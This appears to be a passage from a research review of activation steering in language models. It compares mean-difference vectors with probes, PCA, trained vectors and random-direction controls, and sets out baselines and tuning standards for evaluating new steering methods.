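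Braun also found that a typical pair difference was about twice as long as the mean difference on the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long on the least steerable ones. Because the pair differences' average projection onto the mean difference must equal the mean difference's length, these ratios correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. The ratio also determines how much steering can achieve by Im and Li's criterion. If the ratio is R, adding the mean difference removes about 1/R² of the squared distance between negative and positive activations, which is a quarter when R is 2 and a sixteenth when R is 4.

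On the less steerable datasets, the average pair difference describes individual questions poorly, and this is a bigger problem than sampling noise. With R = 4, the variation among pair differences is 15 times the squared length of the average difference. Averaging over 250 pairs reduces this to 0.06 times, so the estimated average has a cosine of about 0.97 with the true average.

Low agreement between pair differences is a useful warning sign, but raising agreement doesn't necessarily improve steering. When Braun added instructions for and against the behaviour to the texts, the pair differences agreed much more. For most datasets, a vector from ten pairs then had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector, but the resulting vectors steered no better. Every positive text contained the same instruction, which may have given all the differences a shared component that has little to do with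 the behaviour. Vectors from the seven prompt formats had cosines with one another as low as 0.07, but they mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets.

All of this comes from one older model and from multiple-choice questions. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, studied 20 concepts in open-ended text, using three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They built each concept's pairs from five prompt pairs and 100 questions, which let them distinguish two kinds of disagreement. Different prompts can disagree about the direction for the same question, or they can agree for each question while the direction changes from one question to the next. They call the second pattern high granularity and measure it as

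(average cosine within a question) / (average cosine over all pairs)

Concepts with higher granularity had lower scores even after a search over layers and strengths, with a correlation of −0.46. The ceiling therefore seems to be real, but the correlation leaves most of the variation between concepts unexplained. The ceiling also doesn't explain why the mean difference is hard to beat on AxBench, because ReFT-r1 scored well above it there while also using a fixed vector.

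### Detecting a concept without controlling it

The linear probe on AxBench was a good detector but steered badly. Sadeghi and Becker found the same pattern in their truthfulness test, where steering with the best detector had only 21 to 64% as much effect on the models' answers as steering with the mean difference.

Galeone and Ettorre (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found an even wider gap. A direction in the activations perfectly separated real from invented entities, but it was about 83 degrees from the direction that makes the model refuse to answer. In Gemma-2-2B, turning it 15 degrees towards the refusal direction produced refusals in 73% and 60% of cases for two new categories of entity, with 1.8% false positives. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that probes for human values in Llama-3.1-8B were nearly perpendicular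 to directions computed from contrasting texts. However, some of its evidence that the contrasts control the output comes from prompting the model with personas, not from adding vectors.

The most discouraging result comes from *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, for hallucination on 500 trivia questions each. Probes trained on the activations predicted moderately well whether an answer would be wrong, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.58 to 0.73. But steering did not correct a single wrong answer in any model, at any of six strengths.

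Roy and colleagues reduced the activations to the principal components that held 95% of the variance, then used the difference between the class averages as the steering vector, rather than the probe's weights. This is a mean difference filtered through PCA, so the result doesn't show that a mean difference would have succeeded where a probe failed. They also added the vector at only one layer and one token, just before the answer, and they acknowledge that a broader intervention might work.

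The goal may have been unrealistic, since every question has a different correct answer and a single direction can't supply all of them. Sadeghi and Becker had more success with a vector that makes a model say it doesn't know. On the PopQA trivia questions, they identified uncertain errors, where the model gave different wrong answers when asked repeatedly. With steering, the share of these questions that the model declined to answer rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. On confident errors, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. Steering rarely produced correct answers, even to questions the model had answered correctly at least once in repeated sampling, and a random direction produced about as many.

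In Roy and colleagues' study, the probability that a model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better than the probes did in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The probes' advantage is that they work before the model has written anything.

### Comparing a vector with random directions

Many papers show that a steering vector works by comparing it with a random vector of the same length. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so this is an easy test to pass. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, compared a mean difference with three families of alternatives:

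- Random directions, drawn from the whole activation space.
- Random directions within the top eight principal components of the activations.
- Sign-randomised directions, which average the same pair differences after reversing a random selection of them.

The main test used Qwen3-14B at layer 28, with 128 questions that measure whether the model answers truthfully or agrees with the user. Luo and colleagues drew 320 vectors from each family and set each vector's strength so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. On their scale, the mean difference had an effect of 4.23.

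| Family | Standard deviation of the cosine with the mean difference | Effect exceeded by 5% of vectors | Vectors that beat the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within eight components | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-randomised | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Luo and colleagues set a 1% significance level in advance. At that level, the mean difference had a significantly larger average effect than the first two families, but not than the sign-randomised vectors (p = 0.016).

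This failure is less damaging than it looks, because many sign-randomised vectors resemble the mean difference. With 100 pairs, the random signs typically add up to about +10 or −10, which leaves about a tenth of the average difference in the result. The variation between pairs also shrinks to about a tenth, and scaling the vector back up restores both, so using more pairs doesn't remove the resemblance. A quarter of the sign-randomised vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the mean difference, and all four that beat it had cosines above 0.8.

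The relation between direction and effect is more informative. Luo and colleagues sorted all 960 vectors by their cosine with the mean difference.

| Average cosine | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the mean difference's effect | 29% | 54% | 73% | 85% | 91% | 97% |

A vector 73 degrees away from the mean difference had almost three quarters of the mean difference's effect. If other behaviours show the same pattern, quite different vectors will often get similar scores, and refining a direction that is already roughly right will help little. This may be one of the better explanations for why so many methods score close to the mean difference. But the evidence so far comes from one behaviour at one layer, and Luo and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the main results.

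The pattern also makes PCA easy to overrate. Someone who tries 20 random directions within the top eight components and keeps the best can expect about 90% of the mean difference's effect without finding anything specific to the concept.

A large average effect can also hide other problems. The seventh-worst of the 128 questions moved clearly in the wrong direction, and on this stricter measure the mean difference did not stand out from any of the three families. In a follow-up with 64 facts, Luo and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite one prompt in which the user was wrong and another in which the user was right, and scored the answers in two ways. Both scores improved for both models when the user was wrong, but three of the four got worse when the user was right. In those three cases, the vector apparently made the model contradict the user whether or not the user was right.

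The full test is demanding but not impossible. Vectors for switching from English to French passed it in both models.

### What stronger methods add

Methods that clearly beat the mean difference usually have access to information that it lacks. For trained vectors, this is information about the model's output. Luo and colleagues give an approximation that shows why it matters. For a small push along v, the change in a score, at a fixed side effect κ, is about

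√(2κ) · vᵀg / √(vᵀFv)

Here g measures how quickly the score rises as each entry of the activation grows, and the matrix F (the Fisher information) measures how strongly a push disturbs the model's predictions. The best direction is F⁻¹g. Suppose g is (1, 1) and F is diag(1, 4), so pushing along the second entry disturbs the predictions more. The direction (1, 1) then raises the score by 0.89√(2κ), while the best direction, (4, 1), raises it by 1.12√(2κ), or 25% more.

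The mean difference uses neither g nor F. Training uses g through the gradients of the output, computed at the strength used for steering, where the linear approximation may no longer hold. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that trained vectors have a better trade-off between effect and side effects. It may also explain why RePS could make a model use a particular word when averages could not.

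Adjusting the steering strength to the input also helps, and probes are useful for this. Sadeghi and Becker used a probe to decide which questions to steer, and used the mean difference as the steering vector. Steering every question made Llama decline to answer 7% of the questions it had previously got right. Steering only the questions the probe flagged reduced this to 2% and kept 65% of the benefit on uncertain errors.

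Steering every question more weakly would also have lost fewer correct answers, so Sadeghi and Becker compared the two approaches at an equal loss of correct answers. On uncertain errors, selective steering raised the share of questions the model declined by more than steering every question did: 29 points versus 25 in Llama, 25 versus 12 in Qwen, and 17 versus 15 in Gemma. Questions could also be selected without a probe, using the model's uncertainty about its first answer token, which worked better than the probe in Llama but not in Qwen or Gemma.

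The remaining improvement is to remove unwanted variation explicitly, as Contrastive Covariance Steering does. Robertson and colleagues recommend simpler fixes, such as scaling all pair differences to the same length before averaging so that a few large ones don't dominate. These helped mainly with low-granularity concepts. Improving the average does little when the right direction changes from question to question.

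### Were the rivals poorly tuned?

Some baselines may look strong only because researchers tuned the competing methods badly. Robertson and colleagues argue that testing every concept at the same layer and strength can make a good direction look useless. In their experiments, an automatic search needed an average of 13.7 trials to reach 95% of the best score it eventually found. Restricting the search to the 15 layers where the pair differences agreed most reduced this to 8.2 trials. The restriction noticeably lowered the score for 8 of the 60 combinations of concept and model, by up to 10.8 points out of 100.

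Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, measured how much tuning the mean difference itself needs. They tested five behaviours in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Trying 22 layers at five strengths takes 110 runs for each behaviour. On multiple-choice questions, using only the layer with the highest d′ took five runs and gave a median of 83% of the best possible gain, while trying the top three layers took 15 runs and gave 97%. The top three layers also worked well for open-ended text, with medians of 90 to 100%. But a response's position along the mean difference did not reliably predict whether steering had succeeded.

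The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of method. For hallucination in Gemma, the mean difference reached 72% at the layer with the highest d′ and 96% at the best layer, a difference of 24 points, which is larger than many published gaps between methods.

The objection has some force, but it applies in both directions. Poor choices of feature or strength held back the SAEs on AxBench and probably the PCA vectors in Im and Li's test, while Contrastive Covariance Steering had more settings to tune than the baselines it beat. Unequal tuning therefore casts doubt on small differences, whichever method they favor. It is a less convincing explanation for PCA's poor results in the language tests, where the researchers tuned both the layer and the strength.

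There is also a trap in using d′ for tuning. For a direction v, it equals

vᵀ(m⁺ − m⁻) / √(vᵀWv)

and LDA is the method that maximises this ratio. Choosing between directions by their d′ would therefore favour good detectors, which often steer badly. It is safer to use d′ only to choose the layer for a given method.

### The comparison a new method should pass

A new steering method should beat at least four baselines, each of which rules out a simpler explanation for its success.

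| Baseline | What a win over it rules out |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | that the average shift is sufficient |
| Uncentred difference SVD | that the gain comes only from giving some pairs more weight |
| Mean difference projected onto the top k components, with k tuned | that the gain comes only from filtering out noise |
| Prompting, with several wordings tried | that changing the activations is unnecessary |

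All methods should use the same texts and token positions, search the same layers, and get the same number of trials, including trials spent on extra parameters such as k. Researchers should choose the settings on different prompts from those used for the final scores. They should compare steering methods at equal side effects, for example by matching the change in predictions on unrelated text. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) matches methods by angle instead, which puts rotations on a common scale but leaves ordinary vector addition with its own range of strengths.

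Vectors with shuffled labels or random signs are better controls than purely random ones, if researchers also report how similar they are to the real vector. The results should include the share of prompts that moved the wrong way, since an average can hide the third of prompts that Braun found unreliable. It also makes sense to repeat the comparison with a few dozen examples and with several hundred, because the ranking of methods can change with the amount of data.

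The main experiment in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* comes close to this standard. Apart from the unequal tuning, it falls short only because its SVD baseline doesn't use pair differences and its prompt is untuned.

The test sets also need to be large enough. With 50 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, compared with about 2 for 500 questions. Hundia and colleagues used 50 questions for tuning and 50 for testing. In one case, they tried 110 settings on the tuning questions, and the best one raised Llama's test score from 86% to 88%, a difference of one question.
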